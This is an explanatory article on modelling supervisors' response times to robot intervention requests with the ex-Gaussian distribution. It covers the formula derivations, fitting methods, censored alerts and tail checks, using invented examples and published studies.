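# Ex-Gaussian models of supervisors' response times to robot alerts, and the timing of requests for intervention

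## What happens between a robot's alert and a supervisor's intervention?

Many robots that work mostly on their own can alert a person elsewhere when they meet a situation they cannot handle. That person is a supervisor, someone who monitors one or more automated systems and acts only when needed. ("Operator" is a broader term for anyone who runs such a system, including by steering it by hand.) An alert that asks the supervisor to act, for example by giving the robot a new route, is an intervention request. Supervisors take longer to respond to some requests than to others, so a robot needs a model of how response times vary to send its requests early enough. A common choice is the ex-Gaussian distribution, which treats each response time as the sum of a normally distributed random delay and an exponentially distributed one. Few published studies fit it to supervisors' responses to robots,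 so much of what engineers can say about when to send requests comes from laboratory and driving tasks or follows from assumptions.

### A stuck robot and a busy supervisor

A tracked robot exploring an unmapped tunnel stops against an obstacle in a narrow passage, and its planning software can't find a way forward. Its remote supervisor is busy at a screen with a second job, accepting or rejecting the labels on photographs of objects the robot has detected. When the robot has not moved for 12 seconds, its software sends an alert. The supervisor can help by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

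The scenario combines two studies from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot in four tunnel maps. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), people supervised a walking robot on a real outdoor course and also had the photographs to check. The 12-second rule comes from the second study, in which one alert system reported the robot as stuck when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in that time.

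For the order of events after an alert, the fullest account concerns road vehicles. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine people with at least a year's experience of teleoperation (operating a vehicle from a distance) to lay out what the vehicle does and what its remote operator does. The result is a sequence of twelve steps, from the vehicle's detection of a problem to the moment when operator and vehicle disconnect. It rests on expert judgement, and the experts put no times to the steps. Cut down to the tunnel robot, it looks like this:

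| Step | In the scenario | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appears | A message opens on the supervisor's screen | Start of both clocks |
| Noticing | The supervisor registers the message | Response and recovery time |
| Dropping the current task | The supervisor leaves the photographs | Response and recovery time |
| Understanding | The supervisor looks at the map and camera views | Response and recovery time |
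| Choosing | The supervisor picks a way round the obstacle | Response and recovery time |
| Giving the instruction | The supervisor places the waypoint | Response time ends as this begins; the rest is recovery time only |
| Carrying it out | The robot drives to the waypoint and explores again | Recovery time only |

Supervisors are normally doing something else when an alert arrives. One of the experts told Wolf and Diermeyer that teleoperation pays only if operators use their waiting time for other work, such as monitoring the rest of a fleet. Every alert is then also an interruption, as McFarlane and Latorella (2002) stress in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*. People do not always leave a task at once. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) call the interval between an alert and the interruption itself the interruption lag, as when a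 phone is ringing but the conversation has not begun. They propose that people who use this interval to prepare find it easier to resume the old task afterwards. If so, a supervisor who finishes the current photograph before turning to the robot responds more slowly but may lose less on the other job.

How well people manage the switch depends on what they were doing. Latorella, a human-factors engineer at NASA, studied airline pilots in a flight simulator and found effects of environmental stress and of how closely the interrupted tasks were related, but not of how similar they were. McFarlane and Latorella report that procedures in that study were about 53% more likely to contain errors when an instruction from air traffic control interrupted them. No one has shown that this figure applies to people supervising robots, although pilots also supervise a good deal of automation.

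Understanding has no fixed place in the sequence. In the experts' charts of remote assistance, where the operator guides the vehicle without steering it, the operator assesses the situation both before and after taking over. This matters for measuring response time, the time from the start of the alert to the supervisor's first relevant action, because the result depends on which action counts as relevant. McFarlane and Latorella list the time to acknowledge an interruption and the time to begin the task it demands as separate measures. For the tunnel robot, the relevant action is setting the waypoint, because a click that only silences the alert leaves the robot against its obstacle. A study that logs the first click instead will report shorter times for the same people.

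Recovery time ends when the robot is working effectively again. Jiang, Paris and colleagues note that with real supervisors it reflects both how fast the person responds and how good the intervention is. In their simulation, users answered every alert immediately, yet under the simple threshold alerts the robot still took an average of 70.5 seconds to recover with waypoints modelled on experts, and 100.6 seconds with waypoints modelled on novices. A perfect model of response time would have predicted none of that delay, though the specific times will not transfer to real robots and people. The paper's definition of recovery time also includes recoveries the supervisor did not cause, such as when a robot frees itself while the alert is still on the screen.

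### Reactions, responses and unprompted interventions

Most of what psychologists know about response times comes from tasks far simpler than responding to a robot's alert. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) showed 1,469 people a black-and-white bull's-eye and had them press a mouse button as soon as it appeared. The average response time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the screen and mouse. They measured each person's movement time in a finger-tapping test and subtracted it to estimate that detecting the stimulus took 131 milliseconds, which leaves about 100 milliseconds for starting the movement.

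In the button-press task used by Woods and colleagues, participants only had to detect a bull's-eye and press a button. They had no other work to put down, no situation to assess and only one possible response, and the next bull's-eye always came within 1.8 seconds. A supervisor also has to detect an alert and move, but the steps between take up most of the response time, which often runs to many seconds. Woods and colleagues counted a press as valid only if it came between 110 and 1,000 milliseconds after the stimulus, a rule that would exclude most waypoint placements by supervisors. A model that fits button presses may also fit supervisors' response times, but that has to be tested on data from supervisors.

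Responses to alerts can also be confused with interventions that the supervisor starts unprompted. Both occur in practice. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying the attention of robot operators, distinguishes continuous monitoring from "manage-by-exception", in which alerts call the operator in. For road vehicles, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, prefer help that the vehicle requests to help that an operator offers after noticing something.

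Only an alerted intervention has a response time in the strict sense, because a signal starts the clock. The 27 participants of Jiang, Sikka and colleagues received no alerts. They watched the robot and placed a single waypoint in each map when they thought it needed one. The researchers timed each intervention against a reference point they chose, the moment when the robot had reached a designed failure and been stuck for 10 seconds. Some participants acted before that point, so their "response times" were negative. Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who said they wanted to give the robot a chance. These times therefore reflect when participants judged that help was due, and a late intervention may be a sign of skill rather than slow reactions.

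The distinction is less clear in the tunnel scenario than in theory. By the time the alert appears, the robot has stood still for 12 seconds in plain view on the map. A supervisor who happened to look up already understands the situation and may place the waypoint within a second or two of the alert, or even before it. A supervisor absorbed in the photographs has to begin working out the problem after the alert. A log of alerted responses will usually include both cases. Participants in the study by Jiang, Paris and colleagues found alerts most useful when they were attending to the photographs, which is consistent with this account, and most participants in the earlier study said they would rather have the robot ask for help.

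### Describing times that vary

Suppose that supervisor A answers ten alerts after 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 14 and 36 seconds, and supervisor B answers ten after 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 11 seconds. (The times are invented.) Both average exactly 10 seconds. Whether either is fast enough depends on how long the robot can wait:

| Time allowed | A answers in time | B answers in time |
|---|---|---|
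| 8 s | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 12 s | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 24 s | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 40 s | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With a 12-second limit, supervisor A misses one alert in five. A's many quick answers offset the two late ones in the average, so an engineer who knew only the average would allow 12 seconds and expect both supervisors to respond in time.

The engineer needs the distribution of response times, which describes which times occur and how often. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that a response has come by time t. The table above gives a rough version of it, with F(12) at 0.8 for A and 1 for B. A percentile is the time at which F(t) reaches a given level. A's 90th percentile is 14 seconds, meaning that nine in ten responses have come by then, and its 50th percentile, or median, is 6.5 seconds. The density f(t) is the slope of the cumulative curve. It is high where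 responses are concentrated, and the area under it between two times is the probability that a response falls between them.

A's times are skewed to the right: most are close together at the fast end, and a few stretch far out on the slow side, forming the tail. The mean of such a distribution is usually above its median, and here the mean is 10 and the median 6.5. When a deadline is much longer than a typical response, whether it is missed depends on the rare responses in the tail. Even simple reaction times have this shape. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* shows curves that rise steeply on the left and fall more gently on the right, and lists distraction, fatigue and loss of attention as possible reasons for the very long times. Those times come from button presses, so a long tail is plausible for the same reasons in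 a supervisor with a second job, but it has to be measured.

One more quantity is useful to a robot that is already waiting. The hazard is the rate at which a response occurs at a given moment, given that none has occurred yet:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

The denominator is the share of alerts still unanswered at time t. After 5 seconds, seven of A's ten alerts are still open, and A answers two of them within the next second, a hazard of about 0.29 per second. After 9 seconds, two are open, and A answers one of them in the following 5 seconds, so the hazard has fallen to about 0.1 per second. When the alert goes out, the robot can expect to wait 10 seconds on average. If A hasn't answered after 9 seconds, the remaining wait is either 5 or 27 seconds, so the average has risen to 16. With B, the average remaining wait falls to under 2 seconds after 9 seconds without an answer. These response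 times are invented, so they aren't evidence about real supervisors, but they show why the shape of the curve could change what a robot should do next.

### How an event ends without the supervisor

An episode can end without the supervisor intervening. The robot may back up, replan and drive on, or the harm may become final. For example, if the tunnel robot's tracks are slipping on a slope, it eventually tips over, and then no waypoint can help. Resolution time is the time from the alert until the event ends in either of these ways. Lead time is the time from the alert until the last moment at which an intervention would still help. It is shorter than the time to the harm because the robot needs some seconds to carry out a command.

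Robots recover without help often enough that supervisors plan for it. A participant in the study by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot jammed against a wall, because it sometimes frees itself in that time. In one of the four maps, the robot did better alone than with human help. Across all four, the area it covered after novices intervened did not differ significantly from the area it covered alone. An early request can therefore interrupt the supervisor for no benefit, which argues for delaying the alert.

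Final harm is a reason to send the alert at once. Each second of delay gives the robot another second to free itself but shortens the lead time by a second. Suppose the slipping robot will tip over 32 seconds after it stops and needs 8 seconds to carry out a waypoint. An alert sent when it stops leaves a lead time of 24 seconds, while the 12-second rule leaves 12. According to the table above, this delay makes A miss one more alert in ten, while B still misses none. If the alert is held for another 4 seconds, A misses only one more in ten, but B misses every alert. The tail of the response-time distribution matters most when the lead time is long, and the middle matters most once the lead time shrinks towards the typical response time.

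Not every robot faces both endings. Automated road vehicles can bring themselves to a stable stop that keeps the risk of a crash low, and Wolf and colleagues' framework assumes that this manoeuvre always succeeds. Under that assumption, a late response mainly causes delay. How quickly the operator must respond still has to be defined and tested in practice.

An event that ends before the supervisor responds also makes supervisors look faster than they are. If the tunnel robot frees itself 20 seconds after the alert, A never gives the 36-second response, the slowest of the ten, and the log holds only the other nine, which average about 7 seconds. Jiang, Paris and colleagues warn that real users may delay or ignore alerts. A researcher who fits a distribution only to the answered alerts will find a shorter tail than the supervisor's response times really have. The unanswered alert belongs in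 the data as a response that would have taken longer than 20 seconds.

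## What is the ex-Gaussian distribution, and how is it fitted?

An engineer can't read the slowest response time in a hundred from ten recorded ones, but can calculate it from a formula for the whole distribution if the formula has the right shape and there are enough data to estimate its parameters. The ex-Gaussian has three parameters, enough to describe a fast majority and a slow tail separately. Its formulas follow from its definition, but the advice on fitting it comes from computer simulations and from laboratory tasks in which people respond within a second or so. Nobody has checked it on supervisors' responses to robots.

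### A normal delay plus an exponential delay

The definition is a sum:

T = N + E

T is the response time. N is a normally distributed delay with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so its values cluster symmetrically around μ. E is an exponentially distributed delay with mean τ, independent of N. E is never negative, usually short and occasionally very long. The probability that it lasts longer than x seconds is exp(−x/τ). It is also memoryless, which means that it ends at the same rate, 1/τ per second, however long it has already lasted.

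Suppose a supervisor has μ = 3 s, σ = 0.8 s and τ = 4 s. On one alert, the normal delay N might be 3.4 seconds and the exponential delay E 1.1 seconds, for a response time of 4.5 seconds. On the next, N might be 2.7 seconds and E 11.8 seconds, for a response time of 14.5 seconds. The second response is slower because E is much longer, even though N is slightly shorter. The mathematics doesn't depend on whether either delay matches anything that happens in the supervisor's mind.

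### Deriving the formulas

At time t after the alert, one of three things is true: the normal delay is still running, the normal delay is over but the exponential delay is still running, or the response has come. Let G(t) be the probability of the middle case. The normal delay is over by time t with probability Φ((t−μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Subtracting the middle case leaves the probability that the response has come:

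F(t) = Φ((t−μ)/σ) − G(t)

To find G(t), suppose the normal delay ended at some moment n before t. The exponential delay is then still running at t with probability exp(−(t−n)/τ). Weighting this by the normal density of n, and adding up over every n up to t, gives

G(t) = ∫ (1/(σ√(2π))) · exp(−(n−μ)²/(2σ²)) · exp(−(t−n)/τ) dn, for n from −∞ to t

Completing the square combines the two exponents:

−(n−μ)²/(2σ²) − (t−n)/τ = −(n−μ−σ²/τ)²/(2σ²) + σ²/(2τ²) − (t−μ)/τ

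The last two terms don't contain n, so they move outside the integral. What stays inside is a normal density with mean μ + σ²/τ and standard deviation σ, and the area under it up to t is Φ((t−μ)/σ − σ/τ). Therefore

G(t) = exp(σ²/(2τ²) − (t−μ)/τ) · Φ((t−μ)/σ − σ/τ)

and the cumulative probability is

F(t) = Φ((t−μ)/σ) − exp(σ²/(2τ²) − (t−μ)/τ) · Φ((t−μ)/σ − σ/τ)

The density needs no further integration. A response can come at time t only if the alert is in the middle case, and alerts leave that case at the rate 1/τ, so

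f(t) = G(t)/τ = (1/τ) · exp(σ²/(2τ²) − (t−μ)/τ) · Φ((t−μ)/σ − σ/τ)

Differentiating F(t) gives the same result. In *ExGUtils*, Moret-Tatay, Gamermann and colleagues (2017) write the density with the complementary error function, erfc, which is equivalent because Φ(z) = ½ erfc(−z/√2). F(t) can be written using Φ, which every statistics package computes, so their statement that nobody can write down an expression for F(t) is true only if Φ doesn't count as an expression.

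The derivation is worth doing because some papers print the density wrongly. *A Bayesian Mixture Modelling of Stop Signal Reaction Time Distributions* by Soltanifar, Escobar and colleagues (2021) reverses the sign of (t−μ)/σ inside Φ. *Beyond Group Means and Into the World of Individuals* by Rahman (2025) omits σ² from the exponent and gives erfc the wrong argument. Both printed formulas grow without limit as t becomes more negative, so neither can be a density, which must integrate to 1. The misprints may not have affected the studies' results, which depend on their code, but anyone who copies either formula into a program will get wrong values.

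### What the three parameters determine

Means and variances of independent delays add up, so the mean response time is μ + τ and the variance is σ² + τ². The skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, comes entirely from the exponential part:

skewness = 2τ³ / (σ² + τ²)^(3/2)

The skewness of an ex-Gaussian distribution lies between 0, when the normal part dominates, and 2, when the exponential part does. The invented supervisor's response times have a mean of 7 seconds, a standard deviation of about 4.1 seconds and a skewness of about 1.9.

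In the ex-Gaussian, μ is the mean of the normal part only, though statisticians often use the symbol for the mean of a whole distribution. If an engineer read μ = 3 as the average response time and allowed three seconds, the supervisor would answer about 7% of alerts in time. Allowing 10 seconds would raise that to about 82%.

The tail shows what the exponential part adds. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives these percentiles:

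| Percentile | Ex-Gaussian | Normal, same mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 5.9 s | 7.0 s |
| 90th | 12.3 s | 12.2 s |
| 95th | 15.1 s | 13.7 s |
| 99th | 21.5 s | 16.5 s |

The ex-Gaussian and normal distributions agree at the 90th percentile but differ beyond it. An engineer who assumed a normal distribution and allowed 16.5 seconds for a response would expect to miss 1% of alerts but would miss about 3.5%. Far out in the tail, every tenfold reduction in the share of missed alerts requires the same extra time, τ multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. With τ = 4 seconds, that is 9.2 seconds, the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles in the table.

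Because the normal part has no lower limit, the model gives some probability to responses before the alert, which are impossible. For the invented supervisor this probability is about four in a million, small enough to ignore. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and τ = 4 it would be almost 2%, and a program that simulates response times would need to handle those cases. Negative times do occur in some other kinds of data. *Social Context Matters for Turn‐Taking Dynamics* applies the ex-Gaussian to the gaps between speakers in a conversation, which are negative when one person starts before the other has finished. The early interventions that Jiang, Sikka and colleagues timed also have negative times.

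The hazard also follows from G(t):

h(t) = (1/τ) · G(t) / (1 − F(t))

The fraction G(t)/(1 − F(t)) is the share of unanswered alerts whose normal delay is already over. It starts near 0 and rises to 1, so the hazard rises and levels off at 1/τ. The invented supervisor's hazard is 0.02 per second at 2 seconds, 0.12 at 3 seconds, 0.22 at 4 seconds and practically 0.25 from 5 seconds on.

Under this model, the expected remaining wait therefore stops changing after the first few seconds of silence. It is 4 seconds whether the robot has already waited 6 seconds or 20. Supervisor A in the earlier example doesn't fit this pattern, because the expected remaining wait grew during the silence. If a real log shows the same growth, the ex-Gaussian has the wrong tail, and another distribution may fit better.

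### Estimating the parameters

The simplest method matches moments. The engineer computes the mean M, the standard deviation S and the skewness g of the recorded times and solves the equations above for the parameters:

λ = (g/2)^(1/3), τ = Sλ, μ = M − Sλ, σ = S√(1−λ²)

Moret-Tatay and colleagues call this the worst possible approach. A few extreme times can push the skewness above 2, which makes σ the square root of a negative number. Supervisor A's ten times have a skewness of 2.27, so the method fails for them. A stable estimate of skewness also takes hundreds of responses per person and condition, and outliers distort it even then, according to Blinch and Cousineau (2024) in *Response time distribution analysis of medium-sized datasets in MATLAB*.

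Maximum likelihood uses every recorded time directly. For any trial values of μ, σ and τ, a program computes the density at each time and adds up the logarithms:

ln L = Σ ln f(tᵢ)

The program then adjusts the parameters until this sum is as large as possible. No formula gives the best values, so the program has to search for them, and it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Lacouture and Cousineau (2008), in *How to use MATLAB to fit the ex‐Gaussian and other probability functions*, recommend starting the search near plausible values and, if it fails, allowing more steps, starting elsewhere or loosening the stopping rule. Their free MATLAB toolbox, DISTRIB, starts τ at 0.8 times the standard deviation.

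Their starting value for μ is the mean minus the skewness. Skewness has no units, so the result depends on whether the times are in seconds or milliseconds. For the invented supervisor, it is about 5.1 seconds if the times are in seconds and 6,998 milliseconds if they are in milliseconds. Subtracting the starting value of τ from the mean instead avoids this problem and gives about 3.7 seconds.

A third method, least squares, fits the curve to a histogram of the times. The result can depend on the width of the bars, and simulations in *How to fit a response time distribution* show that density estimates of this kind stay biased even in very large samples. Moret-Tatay and colleagues got different estimates from each method when they fitted 2,388 times that young people took to recognise words. They estimated τ as 152 milliseconds by moments, 134 by least squares and 140 by maximum likelihood,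 and σ as 27, 48 and 49 respectively. Their Python package, ExGUtils, runs all three methods. Dolan, van der Maas and Molenaar (2002) report in *A framework for ML estimation of parameters of (mixtures of) common reaction time distributions* that maximum likelihood generally performed best in earlier comparisons.

Quantile methods divide the sorted response times into groups and fit the parameters so that the predicted share of responses in each group closely matches the observed share. One extremely slow response has little influence because it counts only as a member of the slowest group. This makes the estimates steadier but discards information about the slowest responses, which determine how often deadlines are missed. Blinch and Cousineau used 20 quantiles, the highest near the 95th percentile. A 99th percentile from such a fit is an extrapolation that relies on the tail being exponential.

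Hierarchical models estimate μ, σ and τ for all the supervisors together. Each supervisor has their own values, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, so the estimates for someone with few responses also draw on the other supervisors' data. In simulations reported in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood estimation of hierarchical response time models*, Farrell and Ludwig (2008) found that hierarchical fits recovered the parameters with less scatter than separate fits. The improvement came from the hierarchy, since Bayesian estimation and maximum likelihood performed about equally well whether the fits were hierarchical or separate.

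The Bayesian version helps a robot because it gives a range of plausible parameters, so the robot can account for that uncertainty when it estimates the chance of a missed deadline. The R package *bayes4psy* includes a hierarchical version of such a model. Engineers should check the priors, which are the ranges of values assumed to be plausible before the model is fitted. Soltanifar and colleagues allowed μ, σ and τ to lie between 10 and 2,000 milliseconds, which suits their laboratory task but rules out the invented supervisor's μ of 3,000 and τ of 4,000.

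### How many responses are enough?

The usual advice is to collect at least 100 responses per person in each condition. This rests largely on simulations, in which researchers draw samples from an ex-Gaussian with known parameters and see how closely a fit recovers them. Lacouture and Cousineau did this 1,000 times for each of eight sample sizes. One of their two test distributions, with μ = 500, σ = 100 and τ = 1,000 milliseconds, has nearly the same skewness as the invented supervisor's. The next table rescales their 95% intervals for τ to a true value of 4 seconds and shows the resulting range for the 99th percentile if μ and σ were known exactly. It's a rough guide, because in practice all three estimates vary together.

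| Responses | Range of estimated τ | Resulting 99th percentile (true value 21.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 to 7.1 s | 5.5 to 36 s |
| 50 | 2.8 to 6.0 s | 16 to 31 s |
| 100 | 3.2 to 5.0 s | 18 to 26 s |
| 500 | 3.6 to 4.4 s | 20 to 23 s |

A hundred responses are enough to tell a slow supervisor from a fast one, but the time a robot should allow for the slowest 1% of responses remains uncertain by about eight seconds. The estimate of σ is even less precise, ranging from 0 to 178 milliseconds with 100 responses and a true σ of 100 milliseconds. This imprecision has little effect on long deadlines, which depend mainly on μ and τ.

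Blinch and Cousineau call 100 responses a compromise. They warn that with only 50, the error could exceed the spread of the response times, while 500 are rarely practical to collect. Even 100 may be hard to get from a robot supervisor, who would need almost 17 hours to produce them at one alert every ten minutes. Responses to alerts that arrive during a busy second task may also need a separate fit.

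When each supervisor has too few responses to fit separately, an engineer can fit one distribution to the group. Blinch and Cousineau compute each person's quantiles, average them across people in a way that preserves the typical shape, and fit one ex-Gaussian to the result. Their simulations suggest that 40 people with 40 responses each give a group curve almost as precise as a fit to 100 responses from one person. The method doesn't provide parameters for individuals or standard errors for the group parameters.

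That loss could be serious because response times vary from person to person. Rahman fitted data from ten people in a visual search task, with 500 responses per person in each of eight conditions, and found that the differences between people were much larger than the differences between conditions. If supervisors vary as much, a robot that uses the group curve will ask its slower supervisors for help too late and its faster ones earlier than necessary.

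Equipment delays cause a different kind of error. Vadillo and Garaizar (2016), in *The effect of noise-induced variance on parameter recovery from reaction times*, simulated samples of 80 responses and added a random 10 to 100 milliseconds to each. The estimate of μ rose by about the average added delay, and small values of σ also rose, but τ showed no systematic change. By analogy, a steady network delay between robot and supervisor would appear mostly in μ. Occasional dropouts lasting many seconds would lengthen the tail, which could then be wrongly attributed to the supervisor.

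### Slow responses and unanswered alerts

Psychologists often remove very slow responses before analysis because they assume the participant wasn't doing the task. For a supervisor, those are the responses that miss deadlines, and removing them distorts the estimate of τ.

Suppose the engineer deletes every response by the invented supervisor that takes longer than 12 seconds, about 11% of them. The mean drops from 7 seconds to 5.9. Matching moments to a very large sample of the trimmed times gives τ = 1.6 seconds instead of 4, with μ = 4.3 and σ = 1.8. The estimated 99th percentile drops from 21.5 seconds to 12.7. A robot that relied on this estimate would request intervention far too late, even if the fitted curve looked good against the trimmed data.

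Moret-Tatay and colleagues propose a more careful rule, which is to fit the model first and then remove responses slower than the time that only 0.1% should exceed. In their word-recognition data, this removed 8 of 2,396 response times. The model predicted only two or three that slow, which suggests that the real tail was heavier than the fitted one. For a robot with deadlines, this mismatch is a reason to question the model before deleting any data.

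Unanswered alerts need a method too. Statisticians call the missing response time censored: the log shows only that it is longer than the wait. It enters the likelihood through the probability of a response later than the cut-off, 1 − F(c), in place of a density:

ln L = Σ ln f(tᵢ) + Σ ln(1 − F(cⱼ))

The first sum runs over answered alerts and the second over unanswered ones, where cⱼ is the resolution time of alert j. The effect is easiest to see in a purely exponential model, where the best estimate of the mean is the total time waited divided by the number of answers. When the robot frees itself 20 seconds into supervisor A's slowest response, the nine answers in the log add up to 64 seconds, a mean of 7.1. Adding the 20 seconds waited on the unanswered alert raises the estimate to 84/9, or 9.3, much closer to the true mean of 10.

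Dolan and colleagues distinguish censoring from truncation. Truncation discards the slow responses without recording how many there were, and rescales the density of the rest so that its area is 1. This corrects for the cut-off but needs much larger samples to work well. An engineer with a log of every alert knows how many went unanswered and has no reason to discard that count.

Psychologists have used censored ex-Gaussian fits in stop-signal experiments, where a person starts to respond to one signal and must hold back if a second one follows. *Bayesian Parametric Estimation of Stop-Signal Reaction Time Distributions* treats each withheld response as censored. This is harder than fitting data from a robot's log, which records when each event ended. Nobody can observe when the person managed to stop, so the likelihood has to average over all the possible times.

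The censored likelihood assumes that when the event ends is unrelated to how long the supervisor would have taken to respond. This may not hold, because a supervisor who sees the robot freeing itself may wait on purpose. Unanswered alerts would then come disproportionately from cases in which the supervisor chose to be slow.

The model also assumes that every alert eventually gets an answer, since F(t) approaches 1. A supervisor who has left the room, or never noticed the message, may never answer. Some stop-signal models add a separate probability that the person fails to react to the signal, and a model of alerts could do the same. Without that probability, alerts that nobody would ever have answered make the fitted τ larger.

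### Checking the tail

Moret-Tatay and colleagues test a fit by simulation. They measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted model. They then draw many samples of the same size from the fitted model, refit each one and measure its gap. If the gap for the real data is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the model fits badly. Refitting each sample matters because a curve lies closer to the data it was fitted to than to other data.

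This test is weak for the slowest responses, which matter most for a robot. Both cumulative curves approach 1 in the tail, so the gap between them is small there even when the model is badly wrong. A more direct check is to calculate the percentage of responses that exceed the model's 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles and compare the results with the expected 10%, 5% and 1%. The check is fairer on responses that weren't used to fit the model. The engineer must also count unanswered alerts if the robot waited beyond the percentile being checked, because leaving them out makes the tail look shorter.

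Small samples limit this check as well. If the model is right, an average of one response in 100 will exceed its 99th percentile. Suppose the engineer rejects the model when four or more of 100 responses do. This rule would reject a correct model about 2% of the time. If the true share of responses beyond that percentile were 3%, three times what the robot had planned for, the rule would detect the problem only about 35% of the time.

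## Why do response times take this shape, and which other models compete?

When a log is too short to test the shape of the slow tail, an engineer who chooses the ex-Gaussian needs another reason to expect an exponential tail. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists proposed explanations for responses to a simple signal within a fraction of a second. Those explanations don't apply to a supervisor who takes ten seconds, but a simple assumption about how busy people check a display leads to the same distribution. Other distributions have rationales at least as good, and none of them consistently fits laboratory data best.

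### The stages of a reaction

Marmolejo-Ramos, Barrera-Causil and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised exponential-Gaussian distribution*, trace the model back to Christie and Luce, who in 1956 treated a response time as an exponentially distributed decision time plus a movement time. McGill and Gibbon (1963), in *The General-Gamma Distribution and Reaction Times*, worked out the mathematics for a chain with any number of stages. Each stage has its own constant rate of ending, so its duration is exponentially distributed. Unlike the ex-Gaussian, their model has no normal component. If all the rates are equal, the total time follows the ordinary gamma distribution.

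The hazard of such a chain rises and then levels off at the rate of the slowest stage, wherever in the chain that stage comes. This lets a researcher estimate the slowest stage from the tail and then remove it. If that stage lasts τ on average, the cumulative distribution for the rest of the chain is

F(t) + τ · f(t)

For an ex-Gaussian, this formula returns Φ((t−μ)/σ), the normal part alone. McGill and Gibbon warned that real data seldom give reliable information about the tail, and that an error in the first estimate spoils the next. They thought the method could work back through one stage, or perhaps two. The method can't recover the order of the stages.

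McGill and Gibbon tested the idea on one listener, who responded 100 times to a tone at each of four loudness levels. Between 60 and 100 decibels, the tails of the response-time distributions had roughly the same slope on a logarithmic plot, which implied that the slowest stage lasted 20 milliseconds on average. A fainter tone should take longer to detect but, once detected, no longer to answer. They therefore attributed the slow exponential stage to the movement.

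They doubted this because responses to the 60-decibel tone came about 45 milliseconds later than responses to the 100-decibel tone. If detection accounts for all of that delay, it lasts longer than the movement, which supposedly produces the tail. The two figures are compatible only if the extra delay hardly varies, or if detection consists of many brief steps, each quicker than the movement. They conceded that the movement might not produce the tail at all.

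Conversely, Hohle, who introduced the ex-Gaussian in 1965, attributed the exponential part to perception and decision, and the normal part to preparing and executing the movement. Matzke and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers explain his reasoning in a chapter of Matzke's *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology* (2014). Hohle assumed that the intensity of the signal affects the decision and that the interval between a warning and the signal affects the movement. In his data, intensity (loudness or brightness) mainly affected τ, while the warning interval mainly affected μ.

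McGill and Gibbon made the same assumption about intensity, but in their data intensity barely changed the tail, so the disagreement was partly about the facts. Luce objected in 1986 that Hohle's results fit many other ways of dividing up a response time, and that the warning interval could affect either part.

Other researchers used the distribution without assigning its parts to mental stages. In 1978, Ratcliff used it to summarise response times compactly and check the predictions of competing theories against that summary. Heathcote, Popiel and Mewhort, in *Analysis of response time distributions*, applied it to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, and the word may itself name a colour. The average times showed only that a conflicting word slowed people down. The ex-Gaussian analysis also showed that a matching word helped. Matzke reports that Heathcote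 and his colleagues accepted that the model describes response times "without the benefit of an underlying theory".

None of these accounts explains the long tail of a supervisor's response times. McGill and Gibbon's exponential stage lasted 20 milliseconds on average. The invented supervisor with τ = 4 seconds has an average exponential delay 200 times as long, which is too long to come from variation in finger movements.

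### A busy supervisor who checks at random

Suppose the supervisor is sorting photographs and looks at the robot's display at random moments, with a constant chance r per second. In a very short interval Δ, the chance of a look is rΔ. The chance of no look in a time t after the alert, which contains t/Δ such intervals, is

(1 − rΔ)^(t/Δ) → exp(−rt) as Δ shrinks to zero

The wait until the supervisor notices the alert is therefore exponential, with mean 1/r. The chance of a look is the same in every second, so the wait doesn't depend on when the supervisor last looked before the alert.

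After noticing the alert, the supervisor has to leave the photographs, understand the map, choose a route and reach for the controls. If these steps vary independently and none accounts for most of the variation, their total is roughly normal. Suppose they average 0.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 seconds, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The means add up to 3 seconds, and the squares of the standard deviations add up to 0.63, so the total has a standard deviation of about 0.8 seconds. With r = 0.25, or one look every 4 seconds on average, this gives the invented supervisor's parameters, μ = 3, σ = 0.8 and τ = 4.

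This derivation rests on assumptions, and supporting it would require eye-tracking data from supervisors. The normal part is also open to doubt, because the sum of only four steps may not be close to normal. Understanding, for example, may take two seconds in an open tunnel and twenty in a cluttered one. If so, that step dominates the total and skews it. Part of the tail would then come from difficult events rather than from when the supervisor looked up.

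If the supervisor checks at regular intervals, the wait before they notice an alert is not exponentially distributed. For example, if they look up exactly every 8 seconds, an alert is equally likely to arrive at any point between two looks, so the wait is uniformly distributed between 0 and 8 seconds. A loud alarm can remove the wait. The table shows the resulting response times, with the later steps the same in each case.

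| How the supervisor notices | 50th percentile | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up at random, every 4 s on average | 5.9 s | 12.3 s | 15.1 s | 21.5 s |
| Looks up every 8 s exactly | 7.0 s | 10.3 s | 10.8 s | 11.7 s |
| Hears a loud alarm at once | 3.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.3 s | 4.9 s |

Random and regular checking both give an average response time of 7 seconds. The regular checker looks up half as often, but its response times have a much shorter tail because its looks are never far apart. By 14 seconds, the regular checker has answered almost every alert, and further silence suggests that the message never arrived or that nobody is at the desk. The random checker has still not answered about 6.5% of alerts at that point, so silence is much weaker evidence of a fault.

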